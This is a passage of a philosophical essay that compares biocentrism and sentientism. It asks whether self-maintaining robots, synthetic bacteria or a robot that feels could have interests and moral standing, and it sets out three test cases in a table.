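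A simpler proposal is that organisms have a good of their own because they are alive. That would be true of the synthetic bacterium but probably not of the robot. In *Nothing Good Will Come from Giving up on Aetiological Accounts of Teleology*, Basl calls it a "central dogma" of environmental ethics that organisms have interests that deserve moral consideration and artefacts don't. Citing life as the reason only restates this dogma unless biocentrists can say what about being alive matters. It would also make a robot's standing depend on which definition of life we choose. The same robot would have standing under Ackley's definition but not under NASA's.

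### Who benefits from a thing's functions?

Taylor answered that a living thing's goals are "original", while a machine's are "derivative" because they come from people's purposes. Basl and Sandler object that a goal can come from someone else and still be one's own. Parents might raise a daughter to want to be a musician, and the ambition would still be hers.

Moosavi offers a better version, which asks who benefits when a part does its job. A car makes noise and carries people, but only carrying people is its function, because only that benefits us. If an identical car appeared in a world without people, it could still move, but moving wouldn't count as success. Breeders gave the Merino sheep long wool for their own benefit, but unlike the car's parts, its heart and legs also benefit the sheep itself.

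The synthetic bacterium passes this test because its membrane keeps it alive, even if its designers want it to produce a drug. Our cleaning robot fails because its brushes and battery gauge are there to clean floors.

The self-repairing robot is harder to judge. The arm that installs its new parts benefits an owner who wants the robot to last. If the owner dies and the robot keeps replacing its parts, the arm still helps the robot continue to exist. That benefits the robot only if continuing to exist is good for it, which is what we wanted to find out.

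Moosavi acknowledges that the argument can't independently establish which things have interests. It assumes a disputed account of functions, on which calling something a function already implies that someone or something benefits. A biocentrist can use the argument to explain why a corkscrew has no interests, but it is unclear whether the argument implies that a machine that maintains itself has them.

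### Self-production

The biocentrists' best reply is that an organism makes and maintains itself. This explains Goodpaster's remark about plants healing themselves, and it excludes corkscrews without appealing to origins.

Basl and Sandler object that many artefacts are dynamic too. A computer speeds up its fan when its processor gets hot, and it can detect and remove harmful files. This is a good objection to the view that self-regulation is enough. It is much less effective against the view that self-production is required, because the fan doesn't rebuild the processor or itself.

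The synthetic bacterium produces itself, so it qualifies under this reply. The self-repairing robot qualifies only if replacing its parts is enough, without having to make them. A robot that made all its parts from scrap would qualify either way. Biocentrists could accept this result, since adding a living robot to the moral community would be surprising but not absurd in the way that adding a corkscrew would be.

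Moosavi doubts that facts about self-maintenance can show that anything is good for a system. One of her examples, from the philosopher Justin Garson, is panic disorder. After an attack, a person worries about having another and watches her body more closely, which makes another attack more likely. She also avoids the place where the attack happened, so she has fewer chances to learn that she is safe there. Each part of the disorder helps to keep it going, but her doctor has no reason to worry that recovery would be bad for the disorder.

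A biocentrist can answer that a bacterium builds what it depends on, unlike the disorder, which depends on a brain and body it doesn't build. This difference makes the bacterium a better candidate for having a good of its own, but it doesn't show that the bacterium's good should matter to us. Dunnington notes that biocentrists might base moral standing on something other than welfare, but they would then have to say what that is and whether a robot could have it.

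### Three test cases

We can compare the two views using three machines. The homeostatic robot is our cleaning robot, and the living machine is the synthetic bacterium. We assume that neither feels anything. The feeling machine is a robot that isn't alive and depends on technicians for repairs, but feels pain when its motors overheat. Seth thinks such a machine is unlikely, while functionalists think it is possible in principle.

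| Machine | Biocentrism | Sentientism |
|---|---|---|
| Homeostatic robot without feeling | No standing, unless self-regulation is enough for a good of its own | No standing |
| Living machine without feeling | Standing | No standing |
| Non-living machine with feeling | No standing on Taylor's version | Standing |

On either view, the homeostatic robot's owner can scrap it, as long as biocentrists have a good reason to deny it moral standing. They have one because the robot doesn't produce itself. Kantor's appeal to homeostasis doesn't justify excluding the robot, since it maintains homeostasis.

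Sentientists and biocentrists disagree about machines that are alive but can't feel. Suppose a laboratory wants to disinfect a litre of synthetic bacteria, which could easily contain a trillion cells. A sentientist would consider only the effects on people and other beings that can feel. But if each cell's interests counted a billionth as much as a person's, together they would count as much as those of a thousand people. A biocentrist who adds up interests therefore has to give each bacterium almost no weight to justify disinfecting the litre. Taylor wasn't a utilitarian and didn't have to add up interests, but his claim that all organisms have equal worth makes it harder to explain why the laboratory may go ahead.

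A robot that can feel is a problem for Taylor's version of biocentrism. According to the notes on *Paul Taylor*, only living things have welfare interests, so only they have moral standing. But if a robot really is in pain, stopping the pain is in its interest. It would be wrong to leave its motors overheating for fun, even if it had no metabolism. A biocentrist can avoid the problem by saying that either life or feeling is enough for standing. The only remaining disagreement with people who base standing on feeling alone would be about living things that feel nothing.

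With this change, an owner who suspects that her robot can feel has a reason to be cautious on both views. If she suspects only that it is alive, her reason for caution depends on how seriously she takes biocentrism.

The care a robot needs would also depend on why it had moral standing. If it could feel but was not alive, running it with hot motors would hurt it, while switching it off overnight might do it no more harm than dreamless sleep. If it was alive but could not feel, hot motors would matter only if they damaged it, but a night without power could kill it if its body had to keep rebuilding itself.
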